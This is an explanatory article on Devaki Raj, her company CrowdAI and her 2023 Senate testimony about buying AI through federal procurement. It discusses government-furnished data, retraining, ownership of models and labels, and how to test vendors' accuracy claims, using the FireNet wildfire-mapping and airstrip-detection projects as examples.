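# Devaki Raj on governing AI through federal procurement

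## Devaki Raj, CrowdAI and the 2023 Senate hearing

Devaki Raj is an American data scientist and entrepreneur who co-founded CrowdAI, a Silicon Valley company that made computer-vision software, which finds and labels things in images and video. CrowdAI sold its software to large corporations and the US military, and the Swedish defense manufacturer Saab bought the company in September 2023. That same month, Raj told a Senate committee that the government was buying artificial intelligence the wrong way. She said agencies treated an AI system as a finished product, like a word processor, when it needs fresh data, testing and retraining for as long as anyone uses it.

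Procurement is how the government buys goods and services from outside suppliers. It matters for AI policy because agencies buy so much of their AI. Senator Gary Peters, who chaired the hearing, said that more than half of federal AI tools came from commercial vendors.

### Career and the sale to Saab

Raj earned degrees in biology and applied statistics at Oxford and worked at Google as a data scientist on maps and Android. In 2016 she co-founded CrowdAI, which she ran as chief executive until its sale to Saab. Saab announced that CrowdAI's operations would move mainly to San Diego and that Raj would become chief digital and AI officer in a new strategy office of its American subsidiary, Saab, Inc. The announcement did not include a price. According to GovConWire's *Saab Advances AI/ML Capabilities With CrowdAI Buy* (2023), Saab's chief executive, Micael Johansson, presented the deal together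 with the company's recent purchase of BlueBear in Britain. Raj gave the same job title on December 6, 2023, in her *Statement of Devaki Raj* (2023) for a Senate forum on AI and national security.

The timing affects how to read the testimony, because Raj drew on her experience at a startup while her new employer was a large defense company. On September 14 the committee listed her as CrowdAI's former chief executive, and she said she was speaking from the perspective of a small business. In *Shaping the Future*, however, Saab publicized the appearance as that of its own chief digital and AI officer.

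### What CrowdAI sold

CrowdAI's product was a "no-code" platform. Customers could use it to train a model to find particular objects in their images, such as factory-line photographs or drone footage, without writing a program. A model is software whose behavior comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

The product's design rests on the same idea as Raj's later advice to the Senate. In *Written Testimony of Devaki Raj* (2023), she granted that the tools for making and running AI are commercially available, but argued that the models usually have to be trained on the customer's own data. This may well be right, but a company selling customization tools would also want its buyers to believe it.

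Outsiders can examine CrowdAI's work on disaster damage more closely than the rest of its technology because one of its researchers published the details. *From Satellite Imagery to Disaster Insights* (Doshi, Basu and Pang, 2018) described a way to use satellite images to find the areas worst hit by a flood or fire. Jigar Doshi worked at CrowdAI and the other two at Facebook; Raj was not an author.

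There were two obvious approaches, and both had drawbacks. One can compare the colors of the pixels before and after, but season and lighting change those colors even where nothing has happened. Or one can train a network to recognize damaged buildings, which takes a large and expensive collection of labeled pictures of damage. Doshi and colleagues looked for ordinary roads and buildings instead, and treated the ones that vanished as a sign of damage. The procedure runs as follows:

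1. A neural network, already trained on general satellite imagery, marks every pixel in the "before" picture as belonging to a road (or building) or not. It does the same for the "after" picture. Each picture thus yields a mask, a map of where the network detected the feature.
2. A comparison of the two masks picks out the pixels that had the feature before and lack it afterwards. The masks are noisy, so the researchers thicken the earlier one by five pixels and throw away any connected patch of change smaller than 1,000 pixels.
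3. The researchers divide the region into squares of 256 by 256 pixels and calculate a score for each, the Disaster Impact Index.
4. They flag every square that scores above 0.01.

The index for a square $g$ is

$$\mathrm{DII}(g) = \frac{L_g}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} B_i}$$

where $L_g$ is the number of road or building pixels that disappeared from that square, $B_i$ is the number that square $i$ contained before the disaster, and $N$ is the number of squares in the region. If the average square held 5,000 road pixels before a flood and one square lost 1,500, that square would score 0.3. Dividing by the regional average is meant to let one threshold serve for town and countryside, and for roads and buildings alike.

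Most of the filtering happens before the threshold is applied, and the threshold filters out less than it appears to. A square has 65,536 pixels, so the average in the denominator can't exceed that, and a patch of 1,000 lost pixels inside one square must score at least 0.015. Any such patch that survives the clean-up in step 2 will therefore trigger a flag.

The researchers combined two public collections for training, SpaceNet and DeepGlobe, in which each pixel covers 30 to 50 centimeters of ground. They also trained a road model on coarser images from the satellite company Planet Labs, at about three meters per pixel. They tested the method on two disasters, tracking roads over about 143 square kilometers near Sugar Land, Texas, for the flooding from Hurricane Harvey, and buildings over about 120 square kilometers for the Santa Rosa fire in California.

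In the scores below, precision is the share of flagged places that were correct, recall is the share of the true places that the method found, and F1 combines the two into one number that is high only if both are high.

| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood: lost roads, pixel by pixel | 63.1% | 67.9% | 65.4% |
| Flood: lost roads, by square | 75.9% | 87.2% | 81.2% |
| Flood: area that annotators judged affected | 88.8% | 50.5% | 64.4% |
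| Fire: lost buildings, pixel by pixel | 72.4% | 81.7% | 76.8% |
| Fire: lost buildings, by square | 81.8% | 85.4% | 83.5% |
| Fire: area on the state's fire map | 81.1% | 73.5% | 77.1% |

The 81.2% and 83.5% scores in Doshi and colleagues' abstract measure how well the method finds squares that lost roads or buildings. A relief coordinator wants to know which areas the disaster hit, and the method's scores for that were 64.4% for the flood and 77.1% for the fire. In the flood, it missed about half of the affected area, but the areas it flagged were nearly always correct. The results are still useful for deciding where to send the first boats, but much less so for ruling out neighborhoods that don't need any.

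The researchers could check the fire results against a map from California's forestry and fire department. For the flood, they relied on human annotators, and they thank CrowdAI's own team for supplying labels. This is not improper in a research paper, but an agency thinking of buying the system would want a test that the vendor did not help prepare.

### Military customers

Peters and Raj gave different dates at the hearing for the start of CrowdAI's federal work. Peters, introducing Raj, dated its contracts from 2019. Raj told the committee that the work began in 2017, when CrowdAI was one of a handful of Silicon Valley companies doing any for the government. Her wildfire-mapping project with the California Air National Guard started in 2018, which fits the earlier date better. Peters may have meant the first direct federal contract.

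The public record of this work includes few dollar amounts for CrowdAI itself. The company took part in the Air Force's 2019 drive to sign up startups through pitch events, in which the service awarded more than 200 contracts worth $75 million in one week, an average of less than $375,000 each. In 2020 CrowdAI announced a first-phase small-business research award from the Air Force and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, again without giving an amount.

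In January 2021 the Air Force added 36 companies, including CrowdAI, to a contract for linking the armed services' sensors and command systems. The contract's $950 million ceiling is the largest figure associated with CrowdAI and the most misleading, because it caps what the government may order from all the vendors combined. A place on the list guarantees a company little beyond the right to compete for orders. A year later, CDO Magazine's *CrowdAI Selected by U.S. Department of Defense to Build Critical Foundation* (2022) reported a further selection by the Defense Department.

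In her December 2023 statement, Raj named three other military efforts without giving dates or values: the Joint AI Center, then the Defense Department's central office for adopting AI; Task Force 59, a Navy unit that tests unmanned vessels and AI in the Middle East; and Project Maven, which drew public protest.

The Pentagon launched Maven in April 2017 to pick out and label objects in drone video, which teams of three analysts had been doing by eye. The labels could help troops choose targets. *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* (2022) recounts that Google employees objected in 2018, several resigned, and Google let its contract lapse. Smaller companies met the same objection. Liz O'Sullivan left the startup Clarifai in January 2019 over its Maven work. She asked, "What degree of error rate is acceptable when you're taking a human life?" and argued that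 a vision model can only be as good as the labels it learns from.

Other critics objected to the secrecy. In September 2021 Tech Inquiry, a watchdog group founded by a former Google whistleblower, published a report on government purchases of AI weapons and surveillance that included new details about Maven, according to Tech Brew's *New report reveals details on controversial Pentagon surveillance project, and more* (2021). A commentary that month, in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech company involvement in Pentagon’s drone program* (2021), described a network of subcontractors around Maven as "hidden in plain sight". The contracts were technically public, but finding out who was building what took freedom-of-information requests and a lot of research.

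These complaints were about Maven and its suppliers in general, and CrowdAI was a minor name among them. Raj's proposals to the Senate would help an agency find out whether a target-recognition system works, but they don't address O'Sullivan's objection to building one at all. Her examples at the hearing came from wildfires and drug trafficking, and her written testimony mentions Maven only in passing, as an early program with a willingness to fail fast. After the sale, Saab won a contract to supply AI models for Maven through another company, ECS Federal.

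### How a federal purchase works

A purchase begins when an office in an agency decides what it needs and finds the money. The agency then issues a solicitation, a document that describes the work and invites companies to make offers. Companies reply with proposals, and a selection panel compares them. A contracting officer, the official with legal authority to sign and manage a federal contract, then makes the award, which commits the government to one or more of the proposals. Delivery follows, along with any checking the contract provides for.

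William Roberts, who had run acquisition for the Joint AI Center, compared the usual process to a relay race in which the budget staff hand the project to the contracting staff, others take it from there, and the testers get it last. Roberts also told the committee of a saying in the trade that poor planning equals poor contracting, meaning that an agency should not issue a solicitation until it knows exactly how the project will go. This is sound advice for buying office furniture, but Roberts said it does not work for AI because nobody can know in advance how a model will behave on new data.

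Agencies can avoid much of that planning by buying a commercial off-the-shelf product, which is ready-made and already sold on the open market. Raj objects to solicitations that treat AI as this kind of product. Her alternative depends on government-furnished data, which an agency gives a contractor to train or test a system.

Ownership becomes hard to sort out once a company's model has been trained on government data. When Senator James Lankford asked about this, Raj recalled that CrowdAI and the Joint AI Center had to work out separate licenses for the model's architecture (its underlying design), the trained model and the government's data. Roberts warned that such terms can determine whether a project succeeds or fails. An agency that gets them wrong could end up with a system that only the original vendor is allowed to update.

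A prime contractor holds the main contract with the government and may hire other companies as subcontractors. Saab supplied models for Maven as a subcontractor to ECS Federal. Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), the federal program that made the 2020 award to CrowdAI, funds small companies' research in phases. Defense suppliers aim to become part of a program of record, a project with its own continuing line in the budget. Many never get that far, and people in the field call the gap between a successful prototype and a lasting contract the "valley of death."

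### The hearing of September 14, 2023

The hearing was the third on AI that Peters had convened that year. Its transcript is the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2024). Five witnesses appeared:

- Rayid Ghani, a professor of machine learning and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted agencies to define the problem before shopping for AI and to work from common templates of requirements.
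- Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, asked for thorough evaluation, for disclosure by vendors of how they collect their data, and for more public investment in research.
- Raj spoke as the former head of a small supplier.
- Roberts, by then at the consultancy ASI Government, argued for retraining the whole acquisition workforce and for giving civilian agencies the flexible contracting powers that the Defense Department already had.
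- Michael Shellenberger, a journalist, testified about government pressure on social media companies and the use of AI to censor speech.

Senators Rand Paul and Josh Hawley spent their time on Shellenberger's subject, which took up a good part of the session. Senators asked about Raj's proposals for a few minutes without closely challenging them, and nobody asked what the proposals would cost.

There were four of them:

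1. Agencies should assemble data from their own missions and supply it to contractors, because commercial models trained on public data are not ready for government work.
2. Contracts should pay for retraining, and for the infrastructure it requires, so that a model keeps up as conditions change.
3. Agencies should test vendors' claims both before they buy and after delivery, using statistics and also a judgment of whether the system does the job.
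4. Contracts with small companies should include milestones that lead toward a program of record.

A vendor stands to gain from the first, second and fourth. The third is different because some vendors would lose sales if testing were serious. Raj supported it by describing one of CrowdAI's own failures, an airstrip detector that also flagged dirt roads, and evidence of that kind makes a witness easier to trust.

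### Two meanings of governing through procurement

The hearing's title can mean two things, and the speakers switched between them with little warning. The first is that the government governs the AI it buys, making sure that a system works, keeps working, and gives the public what it paid for. The second is that the government uses its buying power to govern the industry. If every agency demands certain evidence or safeguards, companies have a reason to include them in what they sell to everyone.

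Peters was using the second sense when he said that federal purchasing policy could shape standards across the private sector, in a field that had not yet agreed on how to evaluate AI for risk. Li also wanted the government to set norms for AI development through what it buys. The idea appeals to legislators because it could have some of the effect of regulation without a new regulator. But it works only if companies want federal business enough to change their products.

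Roberts described how the Joint AI Center applied the Defense Department's five principles for responsible AI to procurement. It asked bidders to write a plan for following the principles, so that responsible use could count in choosing the winner and, through testing, in judging the winner's performance. But the center avoided being too restrictive because it did not want to scare companies off. Roberts also admitted that after an award, whether a tool works usually takes priority, sometimes over the planning for responsible use. A norm will not do much to change an industry if agencies give it less weight after signing the contract.

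Lankford raised a more basic difficulty when he asked the panel for a concise definition of "responsible use". After a long pause, Raj defined it as equal protection of the American people, so that everyone can benefit from a system equally. The principle is hard to object to, but a contracting officer could not write it into a contract as it stands, because it does not specify what to measure or how large a difference between groups would count as a failure.

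Raj's four recommendations belong almost entirely to the first sense. They explain, from a supplier's perspective, why purchased systems disappoint and what a better contract would contain. Her call for government-wide testing standards belongs to both senses, since every vendor would know what it had to pass. When Peters asked whether agencies could standardize their requirements, Ghani guessed that about 80% could be common to all of them. Raj was wary of starting from general rules. She suggested first finding out what data the government already has, then working out which tasks that data could support and building the standards around those uses.

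## Why purchased AI needs government data and retraining

Raj's first two proposals, on data and on retraining, rest on a single argument. Raj, in *Written Testimony*, spread it over several pages, but it comes down to five steps:

1. A model becomes unreliable when the data it meets in use differ from the data it learned from.
2. Many government missions involve sensors, places and expert knowledge that no public dataset covers.
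3. A vendor therefore can't build a reliable model for such a mission until the agency supplies data.
4. Sensors and missions go on changing after delivery.
5. The model will therefore need retraining, and the contract should pay for it from the start.

Step 1 describes domain shift. Let $x$ be an image, $y$ the correct label for it, and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong answer. A model $f$ then has two average errors, one over the kind of images the vendor collected and one over the kind the agency will feed it:

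$$E_{\text{vendor}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{vendor}}}\,[\ell(f(x),y)] \qquad E_{\text{agency}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{agency}}}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

Training lowers $E_{\text{vendor}}$, but the agency cares about $E_{\text{agency}}$. The two are equal if both sets of images come from the same source. Otherwise, a low value of one doesn't guarantee a low value of the other. Testing on images the vendor held back from training doesn't solve the problem, because those images also come from the vendor's source.

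At the hearing, Raj gave the example of a model built to spot vehicles for a self-driving car being used on nighttime drone video of a search at sea. She wrote that a model can also break after a smaller change, such as a move between satellites of the same constellation.

Step 2 is strongest for secret sensors. As Raj pointed out, a company can't know what data from a spy satellite look like until the company is on contract. The step is much weaker for an office that wants help sorting ordinary letters. Raj overstated it by calling every problem in homeland security, intelligence and public health "inherently unique". If that were true, data from one mission would be no use for the next, and agencies would have little reason to prepare datasets in advance, as she wants them to. Her proposal only requires that mission data differ from public data but be similar enough across missions for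 agencies to reuse what they collect.

Raj advised agencies to list the missions where AI could help, rank them, and start building datasets for those at the top. She cited the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as an example to follow, because it had spent years restructuring its imagery and maps so that machines could read them. She gave no figures for what that work had cost or saved, but she told the committee that waiting for government-furnished data was the longest delay on CrowdAI's contracts. That is a good reason to prepare the data before signing a contract.

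### The California wildfire project

CrowdAI's project with the California Air National Guard shows what supplying data involves. The Guard flies large MQ-9 drones over wildfires and films them in infrared, which picks up heat through smoke. Before the project, analysts followed the fire's edge with the camera's crosshair and plotted it on a map point by point, watching for roads, water and flares that could be mistaken for fire. Mapping a single section could take hours. The Joint AI Center, or JAIC (2019), reported that crews often got new maps only once or twice a day, and that these were often at least eight hours old when they arrived.

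The center hired CrowdAI in 2018 to automate the job. *FireNet* (Doshi, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting software, which marks the burning or burnt pixels in every frame of video. Its eight authors, including Raj, came from CrowdAI, the center and the Guard, so a vendor and its customers were describing their own project.

The researchers gathered footage of fires around the United States and labeled about 400,000 frames, of which about 100,000 showed an active fire. Each video was 150 frames long, so there were about 2,700 of them. Neighboring frames in a video are nearly identical, which makes the collection less varied than 400,000 separate images would be.

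The footage also had to be labeled, which is harder for an agency than handing over raw video. Experts from the Guard and from CAL FIRE, the state's fire agency, first helped define what counted as a fire perimeter. Hired annotators then drew the perimeters, and the experts kept checking their work.

The network itself adapts a published design called U-Net, which shrinks an image to take in the whole scene and then enlarges it again to place boundaries precisely. It had to process more than 15 frames a second on a standard graphics processor. Doshi and colleagues compared four versions by speed and F1 score:

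| Version | Frames per second | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size network | 5 | 94 |
| Full-size, with its own earlier outputs | 3 | 95 |
| Slimmed network | 22 | 86 |
| Slimmed, with its own earlier outputs | 20 | 92 |

Shrinking the network made it fast enough but lowered its score by eight points. The researchers recovered six of those points by also giving the network the outlines it had drawn one, three and five frames earlier, and they deployed this version. They did not report separate scores for different sensors, terrain or fires, which a buyer worried about domain shift would want most.

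Raj told the committee that CrowdAI's early models did extremely well in northern California's forests, where the company had government-furnished data. Then a drone carrying a different sensor, which CrowdAI had not known about, arrived over a fire centered in a suburb, and the previous year's model needed retraining. CrowdAI had already written retraining into the contract, so nobody had to arrange an option or an extension while the fire burned. Raj wrote that delays for such contract changes could be fatal.

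The story fits Raj's argument, but it would be stronger evidence if she had named the sensor and said how far the model's scores fell. The sensor and the setting also changed together, so it is impossible to tell which caused the drop. Shephard Media's *Predator B providing California wildfire recon* (2019) listed radar as well as color and infrared cameras on a Guard MQ-9 over southern California. FireNet was trained only on infrared images, so a different infrared camera might have degraded its performance somewhat, whereas radar images would probably have made it useless.

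A vendor can try to prepare a model for new conditions by altering existing images. Doshi and colleagues rotated, flipped and sheared their training images and added noise, which improved the results. When they altered the images more heavily, the model generalized worse, and they suspected that the images had become too unlike real ones. This modestly supports Raj's view that a model needs examples from the actual mission.

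### Whether real-time mapping arrived

Raj testified that the project had raised output from one map a day to an update every 30 minutes. The gain came from automating the work, so it does not show how much retraining contributed. Thirty minutes is still a long gap for wildfires, which can spread through forest at seven to ten miles an hour. At ten miles an hour, a fire covers five miles between updates.

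The next goal was full automation, from the drone's sensor to firefighters' mobile devices, within six months. Raj wrote in September 2023 that this "will be reality before next fire season". In 2019, when it was about to start field tests, JAIC had already described almost the same goal, which was to show near-real-time fire locations in a map application on responders' mobile devices.

There is little outside reporting on the project. Vice's *Spotting Wildfires Is Slow, Manual Work. AI Could Change That* covered the tests but relied mostly on the people running them, who called the results promising. The one independent expert it cited, Dominique Bachelet of Oregon State University, thought such a tool would be useful but warned that lives would depend on having a good backup. A spokesperson for the center said the manual process would remain as a backup.

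Most of the evidence from after the tests comes from the supplier. CrowdAI's *Automated Wildfire Mapping* (2022) states that the Guard and CAL FIRE used FireNet continuously through the 2021 season, even though Congress had taken disaster response away from the Joint AI Center in 2020. Raj (2023) told a federal advisory committee in June of that year that the model was still in use.

After buying CrowdAI, Saab described a system that delivered maps in under 30 minutes, compared with five or six hours by traditional methods. An expert still reviewed the maps before anyone sent them to the crews. The service is useful and the review is a sensible precaution, but Raj had promised a fully automated system.

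By then the Guard was also developing its own system. In April 2024, Smith (2024), in *Guard Employs AI to Battle Wildfires, Improve Disaster Response*, described Project Theia, which gathers video from many kinds of aircraft and runs AI on it. A captain in the 163rd Attack Wing, the unit that CrowdAI had served, used the phrase "fully automated" for software that draws roads and landmarks over live video. The project's officials expected to support California that season and to have the system fully operational by the end of the year. MeriTalk's *National Guard Embracing AI for Faster Disaster Response* reported in late July that the project was still under way.

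Later official accounts don't mention FireNet. *California Air Guard Showcases MQ-9's Role in Disaster Response* (Derfelt, 2025) describes real-time drone video but not automatic maps. CAL FIRE's *Technological Innovation and Workforce Expansion*, a list of achievements up to 2026, credits live fire mapping to a different program, FIRIS, and to the agency's own Intel 641 aircraft. The Guard may have used the automated version without publicizing it, but there is no public sign that it arrived for the 2024 season. The figures for the half-hour maps also come from the people who made them.

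### An aircraft from a single image

Another CrowdAI product is evidence against step 3. In January 2023, the company announced a tool that identifies military and civilian aircraft in satellite images of airfields. Miller (2023) wrote in *Global Airport Monitoring at Your Fingertips* that users could add a new type of aircraft in minutes from as little as one image, without labeling thousands of examples. Raj told the Senate that a line drawing was sometimes enough.

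The technique, called few-shot learning, first trains a model on images of many objects of a general kind, such as aircraft seen from above, so that it learns the features that distinguish them. The model can then compare a new picture with a single reference example. The vendor still needs a large dataset but can build it once, from images of other aircraft, so the agency doesn't have to supply thousands more for each type.

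Raj presented the tool as further support for her case because a government partner still had to vet it. CrowdAI had taken the aircraft specifications from the internet, and its staff were not experts on the Russian, North Korean or Chinese militaries. This is a good reason for the government to check the product, but it differs from the reason she gave for supplying training data.

Checking a model takes far less data than training one. If an agency tests a model on 60 independently chosen images and finds no mistakes, it can be about 95% confident that the error rate on such images is below 5%, because a model with a higher error rate would get all 60 right less than one time in twenty ($0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$). The agency would need to repeat the test for each sensor and type of aircraft it cared about, but that might still take only hundreds of images, compared with hundreds of thousands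 for training.

Aircraft are an unusually easy case because they have fixed shapes and known dimensions, and enthusiasts post photographs of them online. Fires have no standard outline, so a picture of one doesn't show what the next will look like. The airfield monitor therefore narrows Raj's argument but doesn't refute it. Agencies should find out how much training data a task needs before paying to assemble a lot of it, and should put some effort into test data in every case. Raj gave no accuracy figure for the tool in her testimony, so we can't easily tell how well the single-image method worked even on aircraft.

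### General-purpose models

Raj extended her argument to large language models in 2023, arguing that they learn from a huge amount of public text but very little government information. The general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026 challenge her argument more than the airfield monitor does. They can take on tasks they weren't specifically trained for, and many accept pictures as well as text. An agency can also give such a model a manual or a few labeled examples when using it, without retraining it.

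An agency has to supply some information to a model, because the model can't learn secret facts from public training data. But for work with documents, the agency often won't have to supply that information as training data. Raj did not distinguish between supplying information and supplying training data.

The claim holds up better for unusual sensors. Most general-purpose models expect ordinary color images, which have three channels. *Real-Time Wildfire Localization on the NASA Autonomous Modular Sensor using Deep Learning* (2026) used an airborne instrument with 12 channels, several of them infrared. The study trained two networks on more than 4,000 small images cut from 20 wildfire missions, deliberately including smoke, night scenes and things easily mistaken for fire. One network detects whether an image contains fire, with 96% accuracy, and the other marks the burning pixels.

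Specialists were still training on data from one sensor more than two years after the hearing. They needed only about a hundredth as many images as FireNet had frames, though the two counts aren't strictly comparable. This is evidence that training on mission data works, and it fits Raj's account of sensors. To show that it is necessary, someone would have to run a strong general-purpose model on the same images and compare the results. An agency could do this itself before commissioning anything custom-built.

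### Paying for retraining

Raj ran a company that would have earned money from retraining, so her claim that models always need it deserves some suspicion. But witnesses with nothing to sell also thought the work continues after delivery. In the transcript from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Rayid Ghani called for continuous monitoring because both the system and the world will change. Monitoring costs less than retraining and shows the buyer whether the model needs it.

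The way a contract pays for retraining affects the vendor's incentives. If it pays for each round, the vendor has a reason to find that another round is needed. Under a fixed fee for keeping the model's score above an agreed level on recent data, the vendor gains by retraining only when the score slips. Raj mentioned service-level agreements, which set a standard of performance that the supplier must maintain. These suit her argument better than her broader demand that every AI contract include continuous learning, because some models, such as one that reads old printed forms, may process the same kind of material for years.

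Senator James Lankford asked Raj about ownership and how an agency can update an AI system safely. She answered that taxpayers should not be "buying model 2.0 when weeks later, model 4.0 is released". This is her best-known line on the subject, but it muddles the point. Lankford agreed with her and described a weapon system delivered about five years earlier with Microsoft software that had since stopped receiving updates.

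Retraining fits a model to the agency's changed conditions, but a vendor's new release may not. Model 4.0 might do worse than 2.0 on the agency's own images, so a contract should give the agency the right to new versions without obliging it to install them.

Either kind of change requires more testing. A model retrained on suburban fires can become less accurate on forest fires, so the agency should keep its old test images and run every new version on both the old and new sets. It should also keep the previous version in case the new one fails. Most of this can be automated, which saves time when a fire is already burning. Raj did not estimate how much the tests would add to the cost of retraining.

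### Ownership and lock-in

Raj did not describe the terms of the separate licenses that CrowdAI had worked out with the Joint AI Center, but FireNet shows why it matters to keep the parts of a system distinct. Suppose the Guard had wanted another company to take over the retraining:

| Component | What it was in FireNet | What the Guard would need |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | An adaptation of the published U-Net design | Very little, since a competitor could build something similar |
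| Trained model | The numerical settings that training produced | A copy, and permission for another company to modify it |
| Video | Infrared footage of wildfires | The original files, in a format others can read |
| Labels | Outlines drawn by annotators and checked by government experts | A copy, and the right to reuse them |

Labels are easy to overlook because they are neither the government's raw data nor the vendor's model, and Raj's list did not mention them separately. Without them, a competitor would have to start by outlining fires in 400,000 frames. An agency that pays for labeling should make sure it owns the labels.

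Retraining can worsen lock-in because each round fits the incumbent's model more closely to the agency. PropertyCasualty360's *AI to improve proactive and reactive wildfire response* (2019) described CrowdAI as the "exclusive technology partner" on the wildfire project. Ghani warned the committee about contracts that run longer than necessary and don't let agencies get their data out. The remedy is for the agency to secure the rights listed in the table before signing, while it can still choose another supplier.

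Common formats also help, because an agency that uses them can try a new vendor's model without rebuilding everything around it. Michael Wisniewski, the Army National Guard official who described Project Theia to Smith, thought the project's real achievement was standardizing the video from different aircraft so that AI tools could run on it.

### Private and secret data

Some of the most useful data are hard to share. Raj acknowledged legal, privacy and security limits, but wrote that CrowdAI had largely overcome them through "strong relationships" and a shared commitment to the mission. This is the weakest part of her case, because CrowdAI's experience is weak evidence of what would happen with health records or secret imagery. By her own account, its government work used only unclassified data, and the company kept much of that data on dedicated servers or in government clouds.

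Roberts, who had seen the problem from the government's side at the Joint AI Center, told the committee that excessive classification and protection had killed projects. He considered security and privacy essential, but wanted the officials responsible for them to join the planning from the start, when they could still shape a project. For health records, his team had some success with synthetic data, which are artificial records made to resemble real ones. However, a model trained on synthetic data may again face a domain shift when it is used on real data.

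Another option is to keep the data where they are and have the vendor train the model on government computers. That protects the files, but a trained model can sometimes reveal parts of its training data, so the agency also has to decide whether the vendor may take the model away and sell it to others. Senator Gary Peters raised the use of federal data to train commercial models as a privacy concern in his opening remarks. A written rule would serve agencies better than good relationships, which a new supplier hasn't had time to form.

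## How to test what vendors claim

An agency with good data and a contract for retraining can still hire the wrong company. Raj argued that this happens easily because the officials who choose among bidders have almost no way to check their claims. They can't tell whether a company built its model or downloaded it, or how well the model will work on the agency's own data. Companies therefore win contracts by selling what might be possible one day. Bidders risk at most not getting the contract, while the government bears the loss if the technology never arrives.

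Raj called this moral hazard, the economists' term for taking bigger risks because someone else will bear the consequences. CrowdAI had a commercial reason to complain, since a company that thinks its product is good loses business to rivals that exaggerate. But the complaint matches what Senator Peters was hearing from procurement officers, who told the committee that companies were bombarding them with demonstrations.

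Moral hazard is only part of the problem. Before the award, the agency doesn't know which bidders are any good, and a test can help with that. After the award, the winner still has little to lose, and a test changes this only if money depends on the result. Take an invented contract that pays $1 million and costs the vendor $700,000 to attempt. If the government pays in full whatever happens, a vendor with a 10% chance of success expects the same $300,000 profit as one with a 90% chance. Now suppose the government holds back half the price until the model passes a test. With a chance $p$ of passing, the vendor's expected profit is

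$$500{,}000 + 500{,}000\,p - 700{,}000$$

The strong vendor expects to make $250,000 and the weak one expects to lose $150,000, so the weak one has a reason not to bid. Raj did not propose holding back payment, and a small company might not survive the wait to be paid.

### The airstrip detector

CrowdAI built a tool to find remote airstrips that drug traffickers used in South America. Its staff described the target as a long, straight dirt path cleared of vegetation. The tool found every airstrip, but it also flagged many dirt roads, which fit the same description. Raj told the Senate that the false alarms badly hurt the intelligence analysis the tool was supposed to help.

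Its recall (the share of real airstrips it found) was perfect, but its precision (the share of its flags that were correct) was poor. Raj gave no counts, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose a region has 40 airstrips and two vendors offer models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Airstrips found | 40 | 36 |
| Roads flagged by mistake | 400 | 36 |
| Recall | 100% | 90% |
| Precision | 9% | 50% |

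The choice between the models depends on how much time the agency has and how much it values finding another airstrip. If checking each flagged spot takes ten minutes, checking all of Model A's takes 73 hours and checking all of Model B's takes 12. The extra 61 hours turn up four more airstrips, at about 15 hours each. An agency willing to spend 15 hours to find one more airstrip should buy Model A, provided it has the staff. If the analyst has only 12 hours, Model B is far better, because the analyst can find all 36 of its airstrips in that time but would find only about seven by checking Model A's list in random order.

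The two models might even be the same software at different settings. Most detectors give each spot a confidence score, and raising the score needed for a flag usually reduces false alarms but misses more airstrips. An agency should ask for results at several settings and for a list with the most likely airstrips first.

The mistake in Raj's story was to judge the model by recall alone. Raj used the story to argue that numbers are not enough, saying the model had performed expertly "from a statistical standpoint". But precision is also a statistic, and checking it would have exposed the problem at once.

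Her advice to inspect individual results is still good, but for a different reason. A tester can tell from a precision of 9% that something is wrong, but not what. If they looked through 50 of the false alarms, they would see that nearly all were roads. They might then notice that roads usually join other roads while airstrips usually don't, which could lead to a better model.

Even perfect recall on a test can be misleading. A model that finds only 93% of airstrips overall would still find all 40 in a test about one time in twenty. The test can also only include airstrips that are already known, and the best-hidden ones are the most likely to be left out.

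Precision depends on the place as well as the model. In a region with twice as many dirt roads, Model A might flag 800 of them, and its precision would drop below 5%. A vendor's precision score from one region is therefore a poor guide to precision in another.

### Tests before and after the award

Raj wanted agencies to have test data ready when they issue a solicitation, so that they could compare models before buying any. She also suggested competitions whose participants would get favorable terms for selling their products afterwards. Agencies could then judge products by their results rather than by vendors' promises, and a startup could beat a famous company.

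The winning score will usually be too high, however. Suppose 20 vendors each enter a model that is right 80% of the time, and the agency tests each model on 100 images. By luck alone, the highest score will be about 87%. The agency should test the winner again on new images before believing the figure. It should also give bidders a few samples to show the format and keep the rest secret, because a vendor that has seen the test images can tune its model to them.

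The agency has to continue testing after delivery and will need new test images from time to time. Otherwise it will keep measuring how well the model handles last year's conditions.

Raj also asked for government-wide testing standards because agencies' differing ideas about AI confused both buyers and sellers. But at the hearing, she warned that standards written without particular uses in mind would miss what missions need. These positions are compatible if the common standard covers the testing method and each agency sets its own passing score. The standard could require every detector vendor to report recall, precision and the origin of its test data, while the airstrip analysts decide how many false alarms they can accept.

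### What the other witnesses would check

Rayid Ghani's proposal to standardize about 80% of requirements divides them in nearly the same way. In his written testimony to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, he listed questions that any agency could ask: what the vendor designed the system to achieve, whom it fails for, how long its trials lasted, and how it compares with the people now making the decisions. The remaining 20% consists of value judgments about the particular use, such as which mistakes are worse and by how much. Ghani did not want developers to make those judgments by default. The choice between Models A and B is a small example, because somebody has to decide how much missing an airstrip matters.

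Ghani and Raj differed on where to begin. Raj would start with the data the government already has. This is practical and would produce results soon, but it could steer agencies toward problems that happen to be well documented. Ghani would start with the problem and ask whether AI should be part of the solution at all. His approach seems better for deciding what to buy, and Raj's for deciding what to try first.

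He also wanted to measure more than a model's accuracy. According to the transcript from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, he had worked with police departments on systems meant to identify officers at risk of using unjustified force. The departments' requests for proposals asked whether the system would stay online and whether people could log in, but not whether it reduced police shootings.

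Ghani proposed a series of audits covering the values behind the system, how the vendor built it, its effect on the people who use it, and its outcomes. For an airstrip detector, the last two audits would check whether analysts start to ignore the alerts after it mistakes a few hundred dirt roads for airstrips, and whether the authorities stop more flights. The public is paying for outcomes, but they take longer to measure and have many causes, so an agency would still need recall and precision to choose among bidders.

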